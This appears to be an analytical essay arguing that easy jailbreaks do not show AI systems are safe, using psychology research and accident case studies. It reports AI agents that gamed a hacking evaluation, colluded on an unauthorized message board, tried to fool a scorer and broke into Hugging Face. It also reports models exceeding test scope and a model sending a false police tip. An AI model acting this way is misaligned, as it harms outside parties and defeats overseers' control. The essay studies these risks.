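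The word fits the idea of a chatbot that runs on programmers' rules, and it is partly right, since an update did go wrong and xAI removed the offending lines. But those lines only told the model to be blunt and engaging and to match the thread's tone. The praise of Hitler came from what the model had learned in training. The lawmakers had a point there, and Musk himself complained about the underlying model. This doesn't mean that Grok has Nazi convictions, since another thread on the same day could have led it to answer in a different voice.

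### What obedience is evidence of

People who find easy jailbreaks reassuring are right that obedience is no evidence of hostile aims. This is true both when a chatbot gives hot-wiring directions because a user coaxed it and when it echoes an extremist because its instructions tell it to match the other posts in a thread. Concluding from the name "MechaHitler" that Grok was plotting something would be a worse mistake than laughing at the name.

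But the reassuring argument works only if obedience is evidence against such aims, which is a stronger claim. Whether it is depends on how a system with aims of its own would have responded to the same trick. Suppose someone thinks a chatbot is equally likely to have or not have aims that could bring it into conflict with its developer. They expect a chatbot without such aims to fall for a certain trick 95% of the time, and one with such aims to fall for it 90% of the time, because giving a stranger some directions wouldn't interfere with whatever else it was pursuing. (The numbers are invented.) When the trick works, the odds that the chatbot has no such aims move from 1:1 to 95:90, which raises the probability from 50% to about 51%.

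A chatbot's obedience is strongly reassuring only if a system with its own aims would usually refuse. Such a system might refuse a request that conflicted with its aims, for instance if a user told it to abandon a task it had spent days on, and obedience would then be some evidence of harmlessness. Jailbreaks rarely test this. They usually test whether the chatbot will write a certain text, which a system with its own aims might also do if the request didn't conflict with them.

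### Agents that nobody tricked

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. No user had tricked these agents, and nobody at OpenAI had meant them to attack anyone outside the company.

OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. It was clearly instructed to use only one specified weakness. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Agents given an impossible task started looking for ways to cheat.

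OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board that one agent had set up without permission, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exercises. A paper about ExploitGym had also given them the impression that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, so they began a long effort to learn how the scorer worked and to fool it.

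About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face to look for clues. Of the 100 that joined in the busiest hour, 97 had written about getting information on the scorer or access to it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. They did all this because of a mistake, since OpenAI was not checking transcripts in this way and they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

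Words such as "wanted" and "knew" here describe only what the agents did and what they wrote in their reasoning, and leave open whether an agent wants things as a person does. In that sense, many of the agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because that would be social engineering. But these concerns seldom changed what the agents did. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to. They relied heavily on AI models to search and sort the transcripts, and warn that the models made mistakes, so the counts may be inexact.

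The agents were also very easy for other agents to steer, which makes the case a direct test of step 2. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point taken on work that came from it directly or through others. Some agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. "We should obey collective", one wrote. One possible reason, based on an OpenAI researcher's comment, is that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but Wijk and colleagues could not investigate this. The agents' readiness to go along probably helped the attack spread, although the same trait seems harmless when a user coaxes a recipe out of a chatbot. People who find obedience reassuring tend to assume that a human is giving the orders.

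Nobody tricked the agents, so the only people left to blame are those who ran the test. OpenAI's report gives some idea of how well they controlled it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI took offline the system agents had been using to communicate, after finding that they had gained administrator access to it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents were exchanging messages again by a new route. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside the company on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended.

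The agents' orders included a limit on how to solve the exercises, which they ignored to get a better score. OpenAI's report fairly describes their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the exercises, and there is no sign that they bore Hugging Face any ill will. Whether they were still only following orders, or had made passing the test at any cost an aim of their own, is partly a question of definition. But nobody responsible for the agents wanted them to pursue the test that way, they kept at it for days, and another company suffered a break-in. Someone who had inferred from their obedience that they were safe would have been wrong, however we describe their aims.

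The break-in is weaker evidence about the chatbot on someone's phone, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and says that those in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. But the problem extends beyond that prototype. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, though its filters against hacking were off for the test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described similar incidents, and that METR, the research group where two of the three investigators work, had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. A person who jailbreaks a model like Sol and finds it agreeable has seen how it treats one user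 in one conversation, but not what it does on a task that runs for days with nobody watching.

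## Taking gullibility for weakness

Someone who sees a chatbot give forbidden instructions in response to a cleverly worded request may decide that it is not very bright. This makes it easy to accept the third step of the reassuring argument, that anything fooled by such simple tricks cannot do much. Psychologists have studied how people judge one another's abilities and how they view robots and software that make mistakes. Their experiments help explain why this step feels right, though they mostly measured liking and trust and rarely measured fear.

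### Warmth and competence

When people meet a stranger, they want to know what the stranger intends towards them and whether the stranger can carry it out. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) call the perceived intention warmth and the perceived ability competence. In one of their studies, 73 students and 38 other adults rated how American society views 23 groups, using words such as "sincere" and "good natured" for warmth and "intelligent" and "confident" for competence. Many stereotypes were mixed. For example, Americans tend to stereotype elderly people as warm but not competent, and rich people as competent but cold.

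When people judge warmth and competence, they are roughly judging disposition and capability. People pity groups they see as warm but incompetent, and stereotype them as "neither inclined nor capable to harm" anyone else. A jailbroken chatbot fits that description rather well, since it is polite and eager to help and has just fallen for a silly trick. Someone who sees it as a sweet, dim assistant has accepted the second and third steps of the reassuring argument at once, without arguing for either.

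Under this model, people who see AI as a competitor may also be less likely to form this impression. Fiske and her co-authors argue that people see a group as warm to the extent that it doesn't compete with them. Someone who expects AI to take their job has a reason to see a chatbot as a rival, and therefore as cold, even when it blunders.

All of this concerns stereotypes of human groups, and the participants reported what they thought society believes, which may differ from their own views. Researchers have since applied the model to AI. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Xiao and colleagues in which people perceived less risk when a chatbot was warmer, although warmth did not make them more willing to accept it. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was objectively worse. These findings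 support the idea that people see friendly machines as safe. But the machines seemed friendly because of their manner, and nobody in these studies had fooled them.

### Robots that blunder

A blunder can make someone more or less likeable, depending on how competent they seem. Aronson, Willerman and Floyd (1966), in *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness*, played male students at the University of Minnesota a recording of a supposed candidate for a quiz team. The candidate was either brilliant or mediocre, and in some versions he spilled coffee on himself. The accident made the brilliant candidate more attractive to the students and the mediocre one less so.

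If chatbots have the same effect, most people who find a fooled chatbot endearing already thought it was clever. Their affection would then go with a high opinion of its abilities, but step 3 requires a low one.

*To Err is Human(-like)* (Salem, Eyssel and colleagues, 2013) tested how people rate a humanoid robot that makes errors. The robot, made by Honda, told 62 people in Germany where to put nine kitchen items. For one group it only spoke, for another it also made matching gestures, and for a third about half of its gestures were wrong. For example, it might say "put it up there" while pointing down. Participants then rated the robot from 1 to 5.

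| Robot's gestures | Liking | Would like to live with it | Items not put in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.69 | 2.63 | 2.8% |
| All matching | 3.92 | 2.95 | 2.7% |
| About half wrong | 4.36 | 3.90 | 11.1% |

People liked the robot with the wrong gestures best, even though they made about four times as many mistakes with it. However, they liked it significantly more only than the robot that stood still and talked, so part of the effect may be that people prefer robots that move. The comparison with the robot that made matching gestures is a fairer test of errors, and that difference in liking could be chance. Several participants also told the experimenter that the robot was "cheeky" or was "trying to fool" them. They apparently took its errors for mischief, which doesn't suggest that they thought it was weak.

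In *To err is robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) had 45 people in Austria, mostly students, talk to a small humanoid robot and build things from LEGO on its instructions. For 21 of them, the robot made eight errors, such as getting stuck repeating the word "yellow" and telling people to throw three blocks on the floor. These participants noticed the mistakes and liked the robot more than the other 24 liked the faultless version (4.30 against 3.93 out of 5). The researchers had predicted that the faulty robot would seem less intelligent, but it scored 3.33 for intelligence and the faultless one 3.23. The difference was not significant, though a sample of 45 could easily miss a modest effect.

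The kind of error a machine makes probably affects how people judge it. Mirnig and colleagues describe a study by Ragni and colleagues (2016) in which people competed against a robot at reasoning and memory tasks. People enjoyed the contest more when the robot made errors, but rated it less competent and less intelligent. A chatbot that is talked out of its rules looks more like a poor reasoner than a machine with a stuck speaker, so a jailbreak may well lower people's opinion of its intelligence.

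Whether errors make a robot seem safe is a separate question, which these experiments barely addressed. The Austrian participants filled in a questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots before and after the session. Their answers didn't change significantly, and afterwards the people who had met the faulty robot answered much like the rest. One item asked whether robots would dominate society in the future, which is about as close as this research comes to the fear at issue here. The researchers left that item out of the analysis because it didn't fit well with the others on its scale.

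An online survey by Brooks and colleagues (2016), which Mirnig and colleagues also summarise, suggests the opposite. People read about an autonomous robot that either failed or worked properly, and those who read about a failure rated the robot worse on several qualities, including how risky it was to use. People seem to find a robot's failure less charming when it affects someone than when the robot fumbles LEGO in a laboratory and nobody is harmed.

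### Errors and reliance

People also become less forgiving of a machine when their own money depends on it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In some, participants predicted how well business students had done, and in others they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. They could earn a bonus for accuracy and chose whether a person's forecasts or a statistical model's would decide it. Only some had first watched the model make practice forecasts.

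The model forecast more accurately than the humans in every study. On the airline task, the human forecasts were off by nearly twice as much. Yet people who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it, because they had seen it make mistakes. Of those who had watched both, 83% had seen the model do better, but even they were generally less likely to choose it than people who had watched neither. Seeing a human make larger mistakes did not consistently lower people's confidence in the human.

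This tendency, which the researchers call algorithm aversion, doesn't contradict the robot experiments, because a person can be fond of something and still not want to depend on it. It also bears on step 3 more directly than liking does. Participants who had watched the model ended up about equally confident in it and in the human, although it was clearly the better forecaster. They had read too much into its errors. If people do the same with chatbots, a few silly failures could lead them to underestimate what the system can do. (The model was a formula for making forecasts, so the comparison with a chatbot is loose.)

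People sometimes prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation*. This fits the earlier results, in which participants who had not watched the model were more confident in it than in the human. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Jailbreakers do something similar when they get a chatbot to behave as they like. This may be one reason some of them feel at ease with a machine they have just seen fail, though no experiment has tested that.

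Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with chatbots in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*. They had 58 people, most of them young, talk to versions of a chatbot instructed to be more or less warm and more or less competent. On a 7-point scale, trust was about 2.3 points higher for the most competent version than for the least competent, but only 0.6 points higher for the warmest than for the coldest. This conflicts with *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), which cites earlier research that found warmth influences trust in AI more than competence does. Participants also found the incompetent versions more frustrating and no more human.

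So there was little sign of the lovable fool in these conversations. But the pratfall study suggests that people would react differently to a brilliant chatbot that slips once than to one that is dim throughout. The chatbot researchers asked about trust, usefulness and frustration, among other things, but not about whether the chatbot seemed dangerous. A low trust rating could mean that people thought the chatbot was too weak to help them or that they thought it might harm them.

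### Calmer because it worked

For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 working-age adults in the UK three tasks in July 2023: improving an email, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. Afterwards, the ChatGPT group was 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it, and 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial. The two groups were about equally likely to think they would lose their jobs to technology, which was the only personal risk the survey covered.

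It seems that people can grow calmer about AI because it works well for them. The researchers considered the explanation in Step 3 for why fear for jobs had not risen, which is that people tried ChatGPT, found it feeble and stopped worrying. They thought this less likely than the alternative, because the vast majority of users rated the chatbot as useful or very useful. So a calm user may not have judged the system weak, and someone who laughs at a jailbreak may already have been relaxed about AI after months of getting good help from it.

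The experiment took place when chatbots could do far less. All the participants had ChatGPT accounts, though 23% said they never used ChatGPT, and they tried it on ordinary office tasks. The 2026 Annenberg survey, which was not an experiment, found a similar pattern among heavy users. Expectations about jobs have since worsened, at least in the United States, and a similar experiment with current models might produce less positive answers.

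### Easy to fool and good at the job

Gullibility here means how easily someone can trick a system into breaking its rules. It could be a sign of weakness in a machine, but among people it is a poor guide to ability. Between 2013 and 2015, a Lithuanian fraudster sent Google and Facebook fake invoices in the name of a real hardware manufacturer, and the two companies paid out more than $100 million. The invoices looked like ones the companies were used to paying, and nobody concluded from the fraud that Google couldn't write software. Fraudsters often fool skilled professionals because they only have to exploit one habit, such as paying a familiar supplier on time.

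The connection is even weaker for a chatbot. A gap in the examples that taught a model to refuse doesn't indicate how much chemistry or programming it learned from the rest of its training. Once a trick gets past the refusals, the answer can draw on all of that knowledge. Similarly, a burglar can't judge what is in a warehouse by how easily the guard believes his story.

The *State of Jailbreaks* talk mostly credited developers' effort and spending for making models harder to fool. If gullibility measured weakness, the main cause should instead be models getting smarter. On the talk's account, an easy jailbreak shows that a company has put too little work into that particular defence. A very capable model from a careless company could therefore be easier to fool than a feeble chatbot that refuses nearly everything.

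A more capable model could be easier or harder to jailbreak. It may recognize the purpose of a suspicious request sooner, but it can also follow longer and stranger instructions, which gives attackers more ways to trick it. Developers can't simply train away a chatbot's readiness to go along with a user's framing, because that readiness is part of what makes it useful.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were both gullible and capable. They took orders from another agent and were wrong about how OpenAI was scoring them, but neither made them worse at hacking.

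Step 3 is partly right. A system that believes whatever people tell it would be bad at scheming against alert opponents, since they could mislead it in turn. If the main worry is an AI that outwits all of humanity, gullibility is a real limitation for as long as it lasts. But an AI can contribute to a great deal of harm without outwitting anyone. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs a model that is good at programming, and a gullible one is easier to persuade. Here gullibility adds to the danger, and it adds more as the model improves.

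### What a judgment from 2023 is worth now

Someone who tried a chatbot in 2023 and decided that it couldn't do much was largely right. Chatbots at the time mostly answered one message at a time, made things up and lost track during long pieces of work. The survey respondent who dismissed the idea that AI could be dangerous because Siri couldn't take dictation was also right about Siri's limits.

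These judgments go out of date quickly. The evaluator METR tests models on tasks, largely software work, and measures each task's length by the time a skilled person would need. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year, so even an impression from late 2025 is of systems with about a tenth of today's horizon. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

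A time horizon measures ability at software work, and a model with a long one isn't necessarily dangerous. But the long time horizons of today's leading models do rule out the idea that these models can't do much. Algorithm aversion may help that idea persist, because someone who stops using a tool after seeing it make silly mistakes won't notice when it stops making them.

The person who was right in 2023 also had better evidence than the jailbreaks. They could see the chatbot get sums wrong and invent books. The jailbreaks would have looked much the same if the chatbot had been far more capable. People jailbroke ChatGPT within days in 2022 and, according to MIRI, often jailbreak new models within hours. Anyone who judged ability by how easy a system is to trick would have rated ChatGPT in 2022 and the models of 2026 about equally weak.

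## Taking the absence of disaster for safety

The fourth step of the reassuring argument relies on the record so far. People have been jailbreaking chatbots since the end of 2022, many of them for fun, and as far as anyone knows no catastrophe has followed. This step is stronger than the inferences from obedience and gullibility, because counting past cases is a normal way to estimate danger, and insurers do it routinely. But people tend to feel safer after a lucky escape than they should, and even when the cases are counted carefully, a clean record is limited evidence of safety.

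A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster and, by luck, did not. Many harmless jailbreaks are not near misses, because nobody was in much danger, as when a user gets directions for hot-wiring a car and posts a screenshot as a joke. A case is closer to a near miss when a chatbot gives a stranger real help with something dangerous and the stranger happens to be a curious student. Onlookers usually can't tell these cases apart, since a screenshot shows what the chatbot wrote but not why the user wanted it.

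### How people judge a lucky escape

Much of the research on near misses comes from Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University and their co-authors. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss much like the successful one, although only luck had prevented a failure.

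In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on failures but told only one group about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt the risk was lower, but hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from applying rules, so one can change without the other.

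The team next studied hurricanes in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011). In the first of two studies, people who had information about a past near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. This held both for the general public and for people with a specific interest in risk and natural disasters. A press release, Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, calls the latter group "professional risk experts", a stronger description than the paper's. In the second study, participants decided whether to evacuate. The researchers varied the stated probability of damage, and information about a near miss still had a strong effect.

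People can draw different lessons from the same near miss, depending on how they see it. Dillon's *Close encounters* gives the example of a mudslide that heads for a house until a chance arrangement of trees diverts it. The owner might see this as a disaster that did not occur, which Dillon calls a resilient near miss, and conclude that the house is in a good spot. Or the owner might see it as a disaster that almost happened, a vulnerable near miss, and notice that only a few trees stood in the way.

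In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested how people's interpretations of near misses affected their decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and made riskier decisions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held among people with different levels of expertise in the hazards.

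Dillon finds that people take more precautions after hearing about a vulnerable near miss than after hearing about a resilient one. But according to Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant who has reviewed this research, people told about a vulnerable near miss are only about as likely to take precautions as people who have heard of no near miss. So the alarming version of the story seems to cancel the false comfort without adding much alarm. If jailbreaks work similarly, presenting one as a narrow escape may only return the audience to its original level of caution.

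An important weakness of these experiments is that participants mostly responded to hypothetical scenarios, where choosing to stay at home put them in no danger. Evidence from a real hurricane season is less clear. In 1996, Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina, where some people evacuated, but it struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran soon followed. As Dillon recounts, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who had evacuated needlessly for Bertha would ignore the warnings about Fran. They didn't find one, and the earlier evacuations played only a minor role in people's decisions.

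Dow and Cutter published their study in 1998, a decade before the first of the experiments, and asked specifically about wasted evacuations, so it isn't quite a failure to replicate them. But it does suggest that a near miss may matter less when a real storm is coming and people have forecasts, neighbours and children to think about. The experimental effect has held up across several hazards, though mostly in studies by the same few researchers.

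It can also be hard to tell whether someone who relaxes after a quiet spell has made a mistake. People often buy insurance out of fear after a disaster, and those who later let it lapse may be correcting an overreaction. The experiments partly avoid this problem by holding the information about probability constant, so a change in behaviour can't simply reflect a better estimate of the odds.

Fear after a near miss also fades. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* reports a field study and two laboratory experiments on failed terrorist attacks. People reacted strongly at first, as they do after successful attacks, but over time they saw less risk of another attack of the same kind. They also came to believe the original attempt had been further from succeeding, which partly explained why they saw less risk. Their concern about terrorism in general declined more slowly,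 and new attempts revived it.

The participants in that research judged how close an attack had come by comparing it with others they knew about, so two people could see the same event very differently. Hardly anyone knows many comparable cases for AI. A control failure that looks like a narrow escape might therefore seem like a minor mishap months later, even if nobody has learned more about how close it came.

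### Why the same event can warn and reassure

Safety professionals tend to see a near miss as a warning, while most other people find it reassuring. Sandman suggests that both may be reasoning sensibly from what they know. A safety engineer knows at least roughly how many near misses there are for every accident. Suppose one in 100 near misses with a type of tank ends in an explosion. If near misses rise from 10 to 50 a year, the engineer should expect an explosion every two years instead of every ten, and will want to know what has changed. Fifty near misses in a row without an explosion would not reassure the engineer much, because at those odds that happens about 60% of the time.

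A worker who doesn't know the ratio of near misses to explosions gets more evidence from each near miss that they rarely lead to an explosion. After a few hundred, the worker can reasonably suspect that some backup is working and that the tank was never very close to exploding. An engineer who announces the latest near miss as a warning may then leave the workforce calmer than before, which is why Sandman advises establishing the ratio first.

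Nobody knows how many jailbreaks there are for each serious harm. The only figures available are many jailbreaks and no known catastrophe, so it is natural to find jailbreaks reassuring. An expert who calls a jailbreak a warning must be relying on something other than the ratio of jailbreaks to harms, perhaps an understanding of how models learn to refuse or a forecast of what later models will be able to do. If the expert doesn't explain that reasoning, the audience has no reason to share the alarm.

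Sandman offers this as a hypothesis and had found no study that tested it. Some of the experiments suggest it is not the full explanation. Both groups in Dillon and Tinsley's second experiment had the failure data, and the evacuation study gave participants the probability of damage, yet news of a near miss still led people to take more risk. NASA staff, who are presumably familiar with near misses, judged the lucky manager as favorably as the successful one. So people who know the odds can still feel too safe. Perhaps reading a percentage has less effect than years of working near tanks that sometimes explode, but that is a guess.

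Sandman also criticizes safety professionals. After an accident, investigators search for earlier near misses and almost always find some, but they less often check whether the tanks that never exploded had just as many. Safety professionals are also prone to a version of the gambler's fallacy, in which they take a run of near misses to mean that an accident is "overdue". People who see jailbreaks as warnings can make both mistakes. If an AI disaster happens, somebody will find an old jailbreak that seems to have foreshadowed it, even though thousands of others led to nothing similar.

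### What 1,000 harmless jailbreaks can prove

A person who knows nothing about how dangerous jailbreaks are might treat every chance of harm per jailbreak, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the person then watches *n* jailbreaks and none does any harm, Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next one will. When *n* is large, the person can also be 95% sure that the true chance of harm per jailbreak is below roughly 3/*n*.

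| Harmless jailbreaks seen | Estimated chance of harm | 95% upper bound | Expected harms in a million more | Expected harms at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.9% | 9,800 | 29,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 60,000 | 0.0017% | 0.005% | 17 | 50 |

After 1,000 harmless jailbreaks, the estimated chance that the next one does harm has fallen from 50% to about 0.1%, so a person can reasonably relax about the next one. But a million more would still do harm about 1,000 times on average, and possibly around 3,000 times. Jailbreaks can therefore be worth worrying about even when any given one is almost certainly harmless. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if exactly one jailbreak in 1,000 did harm, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing 1,000 in a row without any.

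How much people learn from harmless cases also depends on what they believed beforehand. Sandman's engineer might begin with an estimate of one in 10,000, held as firmly as if they had already watched about 10,000 harmless cases. Another 1,000 would only lower that estimate to one in 11,000. The engineer and the novice can therefore disagree about how much they have learned from the same 1,000 jailbreaks without either making an error.

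The last row of the table uses a real number, from the crowd-sourced effort in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If none of the attacks it collected did any harm and they were typical of jailbreaks in general, the forecast would fall to about 17 harms in the next million jailbreaks. They surely weren't typical, since people join such an effort to find weaknesses rather than exploit them. Every row has this problem, because each forecast assumes that the jailbreaks already seen are typical of those to come.

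### Where the calculation breaks down

The arithmetic works only if the next million jailbreaks resemble the ones already counted, and the models, for a start, are different. A jailbroken chatbot can't give a criminal more help than the model is capable of, and most early jailbreaks were of models that couldn't do much. If 900 of the 1,000 involved systems too weak to cause the harm in question, only 100 are evidence about current ones, and the estimate rises back to 1%. The time horizons METR measures are growing so fast that such a record could soon be out of date, at least for harms that depend on software skills.

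A thousand jailbreaks might cause no harm only because none of the people behind them was trying to hurt anyone. Hobbyists, journalists and researchers probably account for a large share of the jailbreaks that become public, because they publicise theirs. If one jailbreaker in 10,000 wants to do serious damage, there is less than a 10% chance that the first 1,000 include any such person, but the next million would include about 100.

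The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every harm. A person who gets useful help with a fraud has no reason to post the conversation, and the victim may never learn that a chatbot was involved. If people trace only one harm in ten to a jailbreak, a record of 1,000 apparently harmless cases supports an estimate of about 1% instead of 0.1%.

Finally, the calculation treats all harms as equal. In an invented example, one jailbreak in 1,000 leads to a loss of $10,000, and one in a million leads to a disaster costing $1 billion. A million jailbreaks would then cause about $10 million of ordinary losses and, on average, one disaster costing 100 times as much. Someone who watched only the first 1,000 would have a 99.9% chance of seeing no disaster. For people worried about the worst outcomes, this is the most serious objection to step 4, because a short record contains almost no information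 about rare events, however bad they are.

The forecast of 1,000 expected harms is unreliable because some corrections would lower it. Developers fix many jailbreaks once they learn about them, and the success rate of attacks has been falling. A criminal might also have found the same instructions in a library, in which case the marginal risk, the harm that AI makes possible beyond what people could already do without it, is smaller than the total harm. A clean record supports little more than a low estimate of ordinary harm per jailbreak from models and users like those already seen.

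### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation got out and nobody died.

Sandman, who worked on the crisis, says the nuclear industry saw it as a false alarm. The plant had been badly damaged and the staff had made many mistakes, yet the public had come to no harm, which the industry took as proof of how safe nuclear power is. The public saw a serious accident, frightening and vivid enough to overcome the usual tendency to find near misses reassuring. It also had high signal value, meaning that people thought they could learn a lot from it about future risks. Sandman suspects that most safety professionals would call it a near miss and look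 for lessons in it.

The industry had a point, because engineers had put a thick containment building around the reactor for this kind of emergency, and it worked. But other defences failed, and there had been a near miss eighteen months before. A valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and escaped serious damage. Some of the manufacturer's engineers wanted to warn other plants about the mistake, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island in time.

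It helps to ask why nothing worse happened. At Three Mile Island, part of the answer was a barrier built for that purpose. At Davis-Besse, it was largely that the valve had stuck at a lucky time. We can sort jailbreaks fairly well by asking the same question. If a user talks a model into writing something dangerous and a separate filter blocks the text before anyone can read it, the developer has some reason to feel reassured. If the text reaches the user, who does nothing harmful with it, the developer was just lucky in who the user was. Most jailbreaks that people share as screenshots belong in the second group, since the text evidently reached the user.

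### How faults come to seem normal

People who live with a fault for long enough may stop seeing it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this the normalization of deviance after studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber seals called O-rings were meant to keep hot gas inside the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. After some early flights, engineers found that the gas had damaged the seals, which the design didn't allow for. The shuttle had come home safely each time, and over the years NASA and its contractor came to treat some damage as an acceptable risk. On 28 January 1986, after an unusually cold night, a joint failed shortly after launch and all seven astronauts died.

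Vaughan argues that the people involved mostly followed their own procedures and were not reckless. They accepted a little damage, then a little more, and each decision made the next one look ordinary. This seemed reasonable mainly because earlier flights had been safe, much as the lack of a disaster after past jailbreaks makes step 4 seem reasonable.

Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme. Using the method above, someone who knew only that the first 24 flights had returned safely would estimate about a 4% chance of losing the next shuttle, with an upper bound of 11%. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the disaster, reported that NASA managers had put the figure as low as one in 100,000. Twenty-four flights are too few to support a figure that low. The shuttles flew 135 missions in all, and two of them killed everyone on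 board.

Challenger is a single case, and people study it because it ended badly. Many organisations tolerate small faults for decades without a disaster, and few people study them. So the case shows how a tolerated fault can lead to a catastrophe, but not how often that happens.

AI developers may have normalised jailbreaks in a similar way. They release models knowing that somebody will probably jailbreak them within days, and this is now so familiar that it hardly counts as a failure. But their tolerance may be sensible, since they openly admit the problem and keep working on it, and software companies have always shipped products with known flaws. Whether it is sensible or a gradual lowering of standards depends on whether developers would notice jailbreaks becoming more dangerous, and a record of harmless jailbreaks doesn't show whether they would.

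A practice in AI testing fits Vaughan's pattern more closely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of the model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The usual safeguards against hacking were switched off, and AISI had deliberately given the model a live internet connection, as was its standard practice in such tests. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI has since ended the practice. Presumably the practice had seemed safe enough because earlier tests had gone well, but a less capable model might have been unable to do much with the connection.

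### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. The tip was written as if by someone who recalled seeing a person matching the description near the scene, but the website didn't contain a description. The model was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out as part of an automated test. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions didn't mention forms.

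This was a control failure even though nobody had jailbroken the model, since Anthropic says the model should not have submitted the form. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report also describes models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassing a token or fee requirement to reach data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a tool. Some of the cases involved US government websites. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had identified so far "had minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

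The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the website had flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the centre that vets tips, and that the police found no sign of a breach. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". They said their own safeguards had limited the impact, but that this didn't make it less serious for an AI system to present invented information as if it came from a person with knowledge of a murder.

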